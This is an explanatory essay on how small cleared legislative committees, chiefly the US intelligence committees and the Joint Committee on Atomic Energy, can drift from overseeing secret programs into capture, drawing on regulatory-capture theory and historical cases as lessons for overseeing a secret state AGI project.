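# Keeping Small Cleared Oversight Committees Independent of the Secret Programs They Oversee

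## Small legislative committees with access to secrets

A cleared committee is a legislative committee whose members and staff may receive classified information that other legislators do not routinely see. The two best-known American ones are the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1977. Most people call them the Senate and House Intelligence Committees. They oversee the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency and the other U.S. intelligence agencies. Britain, Germany and Canada have similar committees.

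Legislatures delegate oversight of secret programs to small committees because they cannot debate the programs in public without ending the secrecy. The rest of the chamber mostly takes the committee members' word for what they find. The members become nearly the only people outside the executive branch who both know enough to object and have the standing to do so. They are also the easiest people to win over, because an agency with a secret program has to satisfy only a few dozen people, and its own officials supply most of what those people hear. If the program were open, the agency would have to satisfy hundreds of legislators, as well as any interested reporters and outside experts.

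Over the years, a committee can shift from checking a program to defending it. This can end in capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of the body it oversees instead of those of the legislature and public. Scholars have several theories of how this happens. In adversarial oversight, the opposite of capture, overseers test a program's claims independently and are willing to refuse money, compel evidence or object on the record. They can do this and still support the program's purpose.

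The same problem would arise with a secret AGI project, meaning a classified effort, run or directed by a state, to build artificial general intelligence. AGI is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Evidence about how a committee would behave toward such a project has to come from older secret programs, mostly in nuclear weapons, espionage and surveillance.

The American committees are formally charged with both helping the intelligence agencies and overseeing them, and these two jobs are in tension. S.Res. 400, the Senate committee's founding resolution, reprinted as amended in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires the committee to try to ensure that the agencies provide "informed and timely intelligence" and to provide "vigilant legislative oversight". The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (2025) similarly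 describes its mission in its current rules as helping the agencies meet their objectives while guarding against abuses. A member who spends most of the week helping the agencies is doing what the chamber asked, which makes it hard for members to notice when they are drifting away from oversight.

### How the two committees began

Congress did little to oversee intelligence before 1975. Subcommittees of the two Armed Services Committees were nominally responsible, but many in Congress thought them too close to the agencies to be objective. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* reports that critics described the subcommittees' attitude as "benign neglect".

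Press reports then ended this arrangement by describing domestic surveillance of Americans who opposed the Vietnam War and CIA activity around elections in Chile. In 1974 Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment, which barred spending on covert action unless the president reported to Congress a finding that the operation was important to national security. In 1975 each chamber set up a temporary investigating committee, the Senate's under Frank Church and the House's under Otis Pike. The committees documented illegal and unethical activity across the agencies. Church concluded that the agencies' "immunity from congressional oversight" had been a basic reason for it.

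Senators fought over what kind of permanent committee should follow. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration voted 5 to 4 for a much weaker version, over the written dissent of four members. Under its draft, the new committee could subpoena witnesses but would have no authority over legislation or budgets. It would also have no guarantee that the agencies would keep it informed, and it could not publish a secret that the president wanted kept. Senators negotiated a compromise within days and adopted it 72 to 22 on May 19, 1976. Kaiser (1978), in *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, called the new committee's legislative and budget powers unprecedented. The House created its own committee in 1977.

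Both intelligence committees are unusual for Congress. A select committee is normally a temporary body that studies an issue and reports on it, while a standing committee is permanent and can send bills to the floor. *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (Kaiser, 2010) describes them as hybrids because they can report legislation like a standing committee, but their founders gave them temporary, rotating members like a select committee. The founders had just seen two Armed Services subcommittees grow comfortable with the agencies they oversaw, which helps explain the rotation.

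### Clearance, need to know and compartments

American officials classify information at three levels, according to the harm that disclosure would do: Confidential (damage to national security), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Reading classified information ordinarily requires both a clearance and a "need to know". A clearance is an official judgment, after a background investigation, that a person is fit to handle secrets up to a given level. Need to know is a separate judgment that the person's duties require the particular information.

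Members of Congress do not need security clearances. If they did, the executive branch would be vetting its own overseers and could exclude members it found difficult. Legislators have access "by virtue of their office", as *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025) puts it. Since 1995 the House has required its members to swear a secrecy oath before they see classified material, but the Senate does not require one of senators.

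Unlike members, staff generally need a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement, and Congress itself limits the number of clearances. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) sets out the rules. Each representative and senator may have two cleared aides in their own office, though senators on certain committees get one more and a party leader can waive the Senate's cap. For committee staff, the chair decides which positions require a clearance.

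These limits matter because a program of any size produces thousands of pages of technical material, and a legislator with no aide who can read it depends on whoever gives the briefing. Golan Rodgers, a former chief of staff of a House subcommittee, argued in a memo for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC) that Congress has shackled its own oversight by restricting what members and their staff may see.

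Officials divide the most sensitive material into compartments, each with its own list of approved people, and a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to any of them. Sensitive Compartmented Information is the usual label for intelligence about sources and methods. A special access program applies the same idea to a whole activity, such as work on a new weapon, with safeguards beyond the normal ones for its classification level. House rules bar aides in members' own offices from holding clearances for Sensitive Compartmented Information, so a representative outside the committee who is allowed to read such a document reads it without personal staff.

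Members' access differs between the two chambers' committees. Every senator on the Senate committee may at any time see every paper the committee receives. The House committee's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* set the same default but allow exceptions. One follows the statute that lets a president tell only the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders of both chambers and the chairs and senior minority members of both intelligence committees) about some covert actions. A broader exception lets the chair agree to keep certain material from the committee's own members and staff if the executive branch asks in writing and existing law or policy supports the request. The chair must consult the senior minority member but does not need that member's consent. For special access programs, the chair also decides which committee staff have a need to know.

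Both chambers' access rules cover only papers that the committee has received, so a member cannot get a document from the clerk if no agency ever sent it.

### Closed hearings and the route out of them

House committee hearings are public by default, but members may vote to close one with as few as two present, provided that one belongs to the minority and votes on the motion. Its briefings are always closed. The Senate committee can take sworn testimony with only one senator present. After a closed Senate meeting, the committee's security director may require attendees to hand in their notes.

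A secret program has to be discussed somewhere, but this arrangement causes trouble when a member hears something alarming and wants to act on it. Under S.Res. 400, no senator on the committee may disclose classified information alone. The senator can demand a committee vote on disclosure, which must take place within five days. If a majority agrees to release material that the executive branch wants kept secret, the committee notifies the Senate's two leaders and the president, who has five days to object personally and in writing. If the president objects, the committee or the two leaders together may refer the dispute to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and then votes in open session without further debate.

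So the dissenter has to win over a majority of the committee and perhaps of the Senate. A member who loses the committee vote cannot, within the rules, tell voters what the objection was about. Members can file separate views with a committee report, but any classified part stays classified.

Committee members can share secrets with colleagues more easily in the Senate than in the House. Senators on the committee may share most material with other senators who need it for official work. In the House, a member who does not sit on the cleared committee usually has to apply in writing and give reasons. The committee then consults the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the agencies it oversees, and decides by recorded vote. It must also take steps to exclude special access programs from what it shares.

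### Permission and money

Congress controls spending in two steps, which different committees handle. An authorization permits an agency to run a program, usually with conditions and a recommended level of funding, and an appropriation provides the money. The intelligence committees write an intelligence authorization act each year. Section 504 of the National Security Act of 1947 makes this act important by tying the use of funds to authorization of specific intelligence activities, whereas other departments can often rely on a general authorization. The Appropriations Committees provide the funds. Kaiser wrote in 2010 that the House subcommittee on defense spending prepared the intelligence budget as part of a classified annex to the defense appropriations bill.

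Splitting authorization and appropriation between committees gives an agency two sets of cleared legislators to deal with. This can be a safeguard, because winning over one committee is not enough, but it can also let an agency take its case to the appropriators when the authorizers are unsympathetic. The 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It recommended either a single joint committee or intelligence committees with both powers, but Congress adopted neither.

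Most legislators see little of what they are voting on. The Senate passed the fiscal 2026 intelligence authorization in December 2025 as part of the annual defense authorization act, according to Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Warner Statements on Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025). The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on its yearly bill has a classified annex, which the committee's rules protect more strictly than its other secrets. Committee members may show the annex to the executive branch, the House Intelligence Committee and the Senate Appropriations Committee. Other senators may see it only with the approval of the chairman and vice chairman, or of their staff directors acting for them.

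### Present size and party balance

The House committee has grown since the mid-1990s, when House rules allowed it 16 members, with at most 9 from one party, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. The standing rule now allows 25 members, with at most 14 from one party. In June 2025 the House raised those limits to 27 and 15 for the current Congress by unanimous consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (2025). The committee's *HPSCI Members* page lists 15 Republicans and 12 Democrats.

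S.Res. 400, as amended, limits the Senate committee to fifteen members, with a one-seat majority. The Senate has evidently exceeded that limit. Senator Tom Cotton's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025) gives the committee's vote on the bill as 15 to 2, which requires seventeen voting members. With seventeen members, a one-seat majority is nine to eight.

Together the committees have 44 members, in a Congress of 541 counting the House's nonvoting delegates. Both chambers reserve some seats for members of the appropriations, armed services, foreign affairs and judiciary committees, so the group is less isolated than its size suggests, but an agency director could still know every member by name.

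### Devices against the drift, and how to judge them

Legislators and reformers have tried or proposed six main kinds of device to keep such a group independent:

- Term limits move members off before they grow too attached to the agencies; the House committee still has one, while the Senate voted 79 to 6 in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, for a package that abolished its eight-year limit.
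- Appointment rules settle whether party leaders, the whole chamber or the executive picks the overseers, and who can remove them.
- Minority rights let the smaller party act without the chair's blessing, as when five senators on the Senate committee call a meeting that the chairman has declined to call.
- Staffing rules decide whether the experts on the payroll answer to the chair, to the whole committee or to individual members.
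- Wider access lets legislators outside the committee read what it reads, so that an agency has more people to persuade.
- Financial rules restrict members' investments in, or income from, the companies that a secret program pays.

Each device has drawbacks. Term limits, for example, remove members who have spent years building expertise, which is why the 9/11 Commission recommended abolishing them. To judge whether a device is worth its drawbacks, we need to look at what happened where it was used, and asking the same four questions about each case lets us compare them.

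To judge a committee's independence, we can ask who chose the overseers, what they could learn without relying on the agency's account of itself, what they risked by objecting, and what they did. A chair who owes the post to a leader allied with the president may be less willing to object than one whom the opposition picked. Independent information might come from the overseers' own staff, documents, auditors or informants. Overseers who objected could lose a committee seat, future briefings or a friendship, or be threatened with prosecution, though sometimes they risked almost nothing.

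The answer to that question about conduct deserves the most weight, because members tend to describe their own oversight as vigorous, and a budget cut, a subpoena or a written dissent is harder to exaggerate. But the evidence is skewed because much of it stays classified for decades. A committee that looks passive from outside may have objected strongly in meetings that nobody could disclose.

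## How overseers come to side with the agencies they oversee

Most theories of capture come from studies of ordinary regulators, such as the officials who licensed truckers or inspected nursing homes. Members of cleared committees are in a different position because they answer to voters and a secret agency cannot openly campaign for anyone. But the agency controls access, early notice of events and the prestige of being trusted with secrets, and it can partly choose which members get them.

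### Regulation as a purchase

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" it covers. On this view, industries want the state to use its power to coerce for their benefit, through subsidies, fixed prices and above all barriers to new competitors. In return, they give political parties votes and resources, such as campaign money. The public as a whole loses more than the industry gains, but each person loses so little that nobody finds it worthwhile to learn about the deal or fight it.

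Stigler tested this on state weight limits for trucks, which in the early 1930s were starting to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one, which did not compete with the railroad. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long (trucks threatened railroads mainly on short hauls). These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A regulator who cared only about the public would also have let heavier trucks onto better roads, so the result fits Stigler's theory but doesn't rule out that regulators were serving the public.

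Later economists kept a softer version of Stigler's idea. An essay for the fiftieth anniversary of his article in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, complained that Stigler "overclaims". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that a regulation can do real good and still protect established firms. Drug-safety tests, for example, cost small innovators more than they cost large companies. Secrecy rules can similarly protect an agency's sources while also shielding it from critics.

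Stigler's mechanism fits the contractors on a secret program better than it fits the agency, since contractors can give campaign money. But they have a harder time lobbying than makers of ordinary weapons do. Congressional staff interviewed for the political scientist Amy Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011) said that lobbying over intelligence programs is much rarer than lobbying over fighter planes, and that it all happens behind closed doors. Secrecy, however, makes the public's ignorance far worse, because citizens cannot look up the cost of a classified satellite as a motorist in 1971 could have looked up the cost of the oil import quota.

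Stigler thought it useless to preach at captured regulators or the people who appoint them. The only way to get a different commission, in his view, was to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for serving the industry. If he was right, telling committee members to be tougher will do little unless they are also rewarded for it.

### Favors for silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper by the French economist Jean Tirole that appeared in a journal the next year, models how large the payment would have to be. In the model, a principal, such as the owner of a company, cannot watch an agent at work and so hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent. The supervisor cannot forge evidence but can hide it, and an agent who would lose from disclosure is willing to pay for silence.

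To prevent the deal, the principal must make reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the best favor the agent would offer. In a simplified form, let *R* be the reward for reporting, *S* the agent's loss if the evidence comes out, and *k* the value to the supervisor of each dollar the agent spends on favors. Reporting wins when

*R* ≥ *k* × *S*.

Suppose a builder will lose $20,000 if an inspector reports a fault, and the inspector earns a $5,000 bonus for reporting it. With cash bribes, *k* is 1, and any bribe between $5,000 and $20,000 leaves both better off than honesty would. The employer can prevent this by raising the bonus to $20,000 or by banning cash. If the ban leaves the builder with only favors worth 20 cents to the inspector for each dollar spent, the best possible favor is worth $4,000 to the inspector, so the original $5,000 bonus is enough.

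Secrecy can make it easier for an agency to win over its overseers, for two reasons. First, the agency can offer favors that are worth far more to a committee member than what the agency gives up. A private briefing takes an hour of an agency director's time, but it may be worth a great deal to a senator who hopes to run for president and wants to seem familiar with secret matters. Second, a member gains little by finding a fault in a secret program, because the member usually cannot tell voters about it.

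An agency and its overseer do not have to discuss terms. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, whereas the prospect of a future job can make a regulator lenient without one. The regulator only has to notice what happened to lenient predecessors. Access works in much the same way if committee members can see which colleagues the agency calls early.

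Research on Australian nursing-home inspectors gives some support to the idea that past or hoped-for jobs in an industry affect how overseers treat it. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) uses data from the inspectors to separate three attitudes often lumped together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with firms' trouble meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough about enforcement. Hopes of a future industry job predicted the other two attitudes, but past industry work did not.

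The finding suggests that a committee worried about capture should ask where its people hope to work next as well as where they used to work, although nursing homes are very different from intelligence agencies and a lenient attitude may not lead to a lenient inspection. Loch Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, reports that most of the intelligence committees' staff had come from the secret agencies and that a remarkable number went on to jobs there. Johnson, a political scientist who had worked for the Church Committee, also thought that former insiders were often better at telling when old colleagues were slanting the facts.

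### Capture without a bargain

The law professor James Kwak was puzzled by regulators who seemed to have sided with the banks before the 2008 financial crisis without getting anything for it. He thought they had been swayed by shared identity, status and relationships, and his chapter *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* named this "cultural capture." As ProMarket summarizes the argument, regulators lean toward the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they regard as higher in status, and people they know socially. They can do this while sincerely believing that they are serving the public.

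Committee members who read the same secrets as the officers running a secret program may come to see the real divide as the one between cleared people and everyone else. Lee Hamilton, a former chair of the House Intelligence Committee, said of overseers that the agencies "give them a nice dinner, court them, seduce them". Status can also matter a great deal. A senior staffer told Johnson that Senator Richard Shelby "didn't do much" in his early days on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Shelby turned to oversight "with a vengeance" after George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, failed to invite him to the ceremony naming the CIA's headquarters after George H. W. Bush.

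Shelby might have become tougher for other reasons, and the theory of cultural capture has this problem in every case. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause and that data on social ties, such as whose children go to school with lobbyists' children, are hard to find. He recalled in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part of writing the original paper was distinguishing cultural capture from ideology. A senator who thinks that spies need a free hand will vote for the CIA's budget with or without social ties to the agency.

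### The missing fire alarms

Legislators who oversee ordinary agencies have a lot of outside help. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two kinds of oversight. In "police patrols", Congress looks for trouble by examining a sample of what an agency does. In "fire alarms", it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups spot trouble and complain, and then responds to the complaints. If a safety agency ignores a dangerous machine, for example, an injured worker or a union will probably complain. McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress mostly relied on fire alarms, which is a sensible way to spend scarce time.

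Few people can raise an alarm about a secret program, because those affected may not know about it and those who do know may be committing a crime if they talk. Johnson counts four alarms from 1974 to 2003: newspaper reports of domestic spying by the CIA, the Iran-contra affair, an intelligence failure in Somalia together with the discovery of a Russian mole in the CIA, and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Together they led to about three years of intense investigation. In the other twenty-eight or so years, oversight depended on which members chose to monitor the agencies without an alarm to prompt them.

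Alarms raised by journalists and outside groups also affect how members behave before any alarm is raised. Suppose a member values the agency's goodwill at 10, would gain 4 by reporting a problem, and would lose 30 if the public later learned that the member had stayed silent. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, a silent member gives up the reward of 4 and has an expected loss of 3. The total of 7 is less than the value of the agency's goodwill, so the member keeps quiet. If journalists and outside groups raise the chance to 30 percent, the total rises to 13 and the member reports. Secrecy lowers the chance of exposure, so it weakens members' own patrols as well as the outside alarms.

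### Neglect and deference

Overseers can also be weak even if no one has won them over. Zegart argues that intelligence oversight is weak mainly because voters do not reward it. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told her that "no member ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on an intelligence committee. A senator from Iowa has to know about farming, and farm groups supply the information free. No state has a comparable stake in intelligence, and only 4 percent of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory dealt with foreign policy. Few members bring experience of their own. Only 2 of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked in an intelligence agency.

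A captured committee would work energetically on the agency's behalf, whereas members neglecting a committee that voters ignore would often be absent. There is good evidence that members were often absent. Johnson found that, on average, about a third of members attended routine public hearings between 1975 and 1990, although members did turn up for scandals. A staffer told Zegart that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material. Attendance may have improved, since the House committee's minority staff director told Johnson in 2003 that 70 percent of members had been coming to hearings.

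There is also evidence of energetic champions. Johnson (2008), in *The Church Committee Investigation of 1975 and the Evolution of Modern Intelligence*, sorted overseers into four roles:

- Ostriches would rather not know. In 1973 Senator John Stennis, a leading overseer of the CIA, cut off a director who was trying to brief him on operations abroad: "I don't want to know!"
- Cheerleaders see their job as explaining the value of intelligence to the public and getting the agencies more money.
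- Lemon-suckers consistently find fault with American spying and covert action.
- Guardians strike a balance between support and criticism.

Johnson classed most overseers as cheerleaders. But members of Congress often support the agencies they oversee, whether or not the agencies' work is secret. The political scientist Joel Aberbach found that most congressional oversight takes place in a context of general advocacy for the programs involved. Members can also believe, before they ever meet an intelligence officer, that Congress should defer to the president on national security. Johnson thought this feeling was widespread, especially among Republicans, and a bigger problem than co-optation.

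These explanations are compatible, and some reinforce each other. In Tirole's terms, voters' indifference keeps the reward for reporting low, so the agency needs to offer members little to win them over. Members with little time also depend more on what the agency chooses to tell them. The remedies differ, however. Rotating members off the committee every few years may weaken friendships, but it gives a bored member no reason to read the files.

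### Does partnership earn candor?

Many overseers defend close relations with the agencies as necessary for getting information. An agency can nearly always withhold some of what it knows from a committee, and the committee often has no way to find out. If members are hostile, officials will answer only the exact question asked. One former staff director of the House committee therefore called a "spirit of comity" between the branches essential. This argument has some merit. The Congressional Research Service credits the two intelligence committees with creating a more structured, routine relationship with the agencies, and Johnson notes that good liaison officers can build trust.

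But friendly overseers have been misled about what mattered most. In the 1980s the Reagan administration's National Security Council staff secretly armed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, after Congress had restricted such aid. When the leaders of the intelligence committees heard rumors of the operation, the staff denied it to them in person. Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House committee and was by Johnson's account a dedicated overseer, believed the denials. The truth came out in 1986 through a Middle Eastern newspaper.

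Barry Goldwater, who chaired the Senate committee in the early 1980s, disliked the whole idea of oversight and was very sympathetic to the CIA. William Casey, the CIA director, still misled him about the agency's operations in Nicaragua, and Goldwater became more demanding afterward. A senior Senate staffer told Johnson that CIA officers also "flat lied" to the committee in 1995 and 1996 about the agency's ties to a military officer in Guatemala.

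Hostility alone did not make the agencies candid. While the Church Committee was investigating in 1975, a Defense Department truck delivered enough paper to occupy it for weeks, but none of it was useful. Relations were best after a confrontation. William Webster, who took over the CIA in 1987, "set a new standard in comity" with Congress, according to one account that Johnson cites. He arrived in the middle of the Iran-contra investigation, when officials had just seen what could happen if they misled Congress. By 2002, when the committees were mostly rallying behind the agencies, the House committee was owed 87 reports on a single day in May, and 92 percent of them were late.

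The public evidence is probably biased against partnership, because newspapers don't report it when an official quietly tells a chair the truth. But an agency that is frank about everyday matters can still hide scandals, so a friendly committee needs a way to check what it hears. Johnson advised putting suspects under oath and double-checking the rumors even after they testify. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, later told Congress that its committees "could have been more rigorous with me".

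### Evidence that would show capture

Regulatory capture is much easier to allege than to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They ask anyone alleging it to give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, to show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and to show that the industry didn't just benefit from the shift but deliberately pushed for it, hard enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

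In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, arguing that the older such a body gets, the more it takes "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted the railroads would capture the commission, though scholars have often quoted it since as proof that they did.

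They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a new regulator, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. A weakly captured intelligence committee might still make officials write down what they are doing and explain it to someone outside the executive branch, a benefit that would be lost if the committee were abolished.

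The standard is hard to meet for a secret program. Outsiders cannot easily say which policy serves the public when they cannot see the policy, and the agency's intentions are classified too. A decision that favors an agency may also only reflect the committees' formal duty to help the agencies. Outsiders therefore usually have to rely on indirect signs.

Zegart compared how many hearings fifteen House and Senate committees held in 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005. The intelligence committees ranked at the bottom in four of those five years. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, counting classified ones, while Energy and Commerce held 77, Oversight and Government Reform 91 and Foreign Affairs 104. Between 1985 and 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 118 for Foreign Relations, 161 for Banking and 241 for Commerce.

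These gaps are large, but the counts measure only activity. A small committee that writes one large authorization bill a year will look idle beside the Commerce Committee. The counts also leave out phone calls and other informal work by staff, and Aberbach found that staff contact with agencies was the most common method of oversight across Congress. The number of hearings also tells us little unless we know what members asked, since a committee could spend its hearings praising the witnesses.

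Voting to kill a program is a better sign of independence, because the agency stands to lose something. In 2004 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on the Senate floor that the committee had twice voted to end a classified program. *The New York Times* reported that it was a satellite system whose cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and which could take pictures only by day and in clear weather. But the Appropriations Committees kept funding it. Someone who judged the intelligence committee only by the program's survival would have wrongly concluded that it was compliant.

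A committee can also have nothing to cut because it deters bad plans. Intelligence officials talk about "the threat of the green felt table", meaning the prospect of having to explain themselves at a hearing. If that prospect makes them drop a reckless plan, the public sees no hearing and no vote, just as it would if the committee were inattentive. Memos explaining why officials dropped a plan could show whether the committee had deterred them, but they are usually classified.

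Subpoenas, dissents and published reports are imperfect evidence of a committee's independence. A subpoena shows that a committee was willing to compel cooperation, but a committee that agencies fear may get its documents just by asking. Written dissents show that someone objected. Their absence may mean that members agreed, or that they saw no point in writing a classified dissent that almost nobody would read. Published reports can also mislead. Johnson describes many of the House committee's reports under Porter Goss, a former CIA officer who chaired it from 1997, as hard-hitting, even though Goss was more an advocate for the agencies than an adversary. Even the agencies' strongest supporter in Congress could write a report whose main complaint is that the White House has neglected them.

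An independent committee should sometimes learn of a problem before reporters do. None of the four alarms on Johnson's list began with a discovery by an intelligence committee. That counts against the committees, though a list of scandals leaves out any problem that a committee found early and got fixed in secret. Learning of a problem early is also not enough to get it fixed. Between 1995 and 2002 the CIA sent a dozen reports warning of "aerial terrorism" to senior levels of government, including the intelligence committees, but no one, including the White House, acted to tighten airport security.

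Fierce criticism of an agency may be the most misleading sign of an overseer's independence, because it can come from party loyalty. A review of Johnson's *Spy Watching* in the national security law publication Lawfare said that the House committee chairman's partisan antics, apparently directed by the White House, had disqualified the committee from any serious role in investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. Such a chairman may loudly attack an intelligence agency while protecting the president it answers to.

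One way to tell vigilance from partisanship is to see whether members' positions change when the other party takes the White House. Goss went from critic to advocate when George W. Bush replaced Bill Clinton. The votes against the satellite program look much more like vigilance, since members of both parties cast them while Republicans held the presidency and the Senate.

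## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–1977

From 1946 to 1977 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had more power over a secret program than any cleared committee has had since. Its members came from both chambers and both parties, and they were the atomic program's strongest supporters in Washington. They showed most outward signs of independence, including fights over documents, budgets and appointments with the agency they oversaw, but they usually fought it because they wanted it to do more.

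Congress created the committee in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved the wartime bomb project from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Working largely in secret, five commissioners would run a government monopoly over fissionable material and the plants that made it. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said that many members felt "a distaste for the vast dictatorial domestic powers" in the bill but feared for national security without it. A strong committee offered some reassurance, though legislators hardly discussed it on the floor. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who studied the committee's first fifteen years in *The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1961), suspected that the drafters were copying a wartime arrangement in which four committee chairmen approved the bomb's hidden budget among themselves and kept the secret. The Congressional Research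 Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) draws heavily on their study.

### The right to know everything

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nine senators and nine representatives on the committee, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to the committee, and it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send bills to the floor. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed" of the Commission's activities. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department on atomic energy matters and required every other agency to provide any atomic information the committee requested. Other congressional committees did not get "restricted data", the legal category for atomic secrets.

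Senator Stuart Symington sat on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. When his Foreign Relations subcommittee asked where the overseas weapons were, the military refused to answer. He found out only by joining the Joint Committee in 1971, according to a newspaper account cited by the Congressional Research Service.

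The committee also had staff who could understand the information it received. It averaged about twenty, while the law allowed most committees four professionals and six clerks. It set their pay itself and could borrow experts from the agencies, although experts on loan from the Commission were hardly independent of it.

### From overseer to co-manager

The committee did little with these advantages at first. The 1946 act authorized the Commission permanently, so the commissioners did not need the committee's approval each year, and Green and Rosenthal describe the committee's role from 1947 to 1949 as relatively passive. Congress then gave the committee more control over money. The Commission needed authorization for new construction and land purchases from 1954, for a wider range of activities from 1957, and for everything it did from 1963.

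In 1951 Congress added a legislative veto, a procedure for canceling an executive decision without passing a law. Before the Commission could share restricted data with another country, its proposal had to lie before the committee for thirty days while Congress was in session, which gave members time to block it. Congress later applied similar waiting periods to some decisions about classification, agreements with foreign governments, long-term electricity contracts and certain payments to contractors. The committee often got its way without using the veto, because the commissioners knew it could. (The Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.)

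The committee met little resistance on the floor of the House or Senate. It sent identical reports to both chambers, and if they passed different versions of a bill, the committee's own members made up the conference that reconciled the two. Only four of the annual authorization bills needed a conference.

The committee could also influence who ran the Atomic Energy Commission. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman from 1953 to 1958, withheld some information from the committee because he thought sharing it would compromise his confidential advice to President Eisenhower. Before the committee approved his successor, John McCone, it obtained assurances that McCone shared its view of how to run the Commission. McCone later sided with the committee even against the president's budget policies. By 1960 Craig Hosmer, a Republican member of the committee, was complaining that there was only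 a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission.

Members who took part in decisions were harder to mislead than members who heard about them afterward. But they also acquired a stake in the results, since a legislator who has helped choose a reactor project cannot easily denounce it later. Agencies sometimes co-opt overseers by sharing responsibility with them to blunt their criticism, but the Joint Committee's members demanded the responsibility themselves.

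### Who served, and for how long

The law set no limit on how long members could serve, and a seat did not count against a senator's quota of other assignments, so members had little reason to leave. The membership lists reprinted by the Congressional Research Service contain 65 names. By my count, 23 of these members served ten years or more, including two who only just reached ten, and seven served more than twenty.

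 Melvin Price belonged from the first year to the last, and Chet Holifield from 1946 until December 1974.

Many of the committee's members came from places that depended on the program. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, names major laboratories and plants in ten states: California, Idaho, Illinois, Kentucky, New Mexico, New York, Ohio, South Carolina, Tennessee and Washington. Thirty of the 65 members represented these states, and another six represented the uranium-mining states of Colorado, Utah and Wyoming. This is partly because California and New York have many representatives. The Senate gives a fairer comparison because every state has two seats. The ten states elected about a fifth of the Senate but supplied 11 of the committee's 32 senators. New Mexico, home of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had someone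 on the committee continuously from 1951.

Green and Rosenthal thought the committee's mix of regions kept home-state interests from dividing it, though they expected any member to make sure his own state got a fair share of contracts. Kennedy Maize, a critic of the program, goes further in Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, arguing that members took great care to steer spending to their home states. In either case, members who competed over which state would get a reactor already agreed that it should be built.

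Staff also moved between the two bodies. James Ramey worked for the Commission as a lawyer, became the committee's staff director in 1956, and returned to the Commission in the 1960s as one of its five members.

### What the committee fought for

The committee became assertive in late 1949, just after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Strauss, then an ordinary commissioner, wanted to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee supported building it, but most of his colleagues and the Commission's senior scientific advisers were opposed. President Truman ordered the work in January 1950. The political scientist H. L. Nieburg wrote in 1962 that the committee had received credit for the decision. That credit is probably too generous, since Truman made the decision and Strauss had lobbied hard for it.

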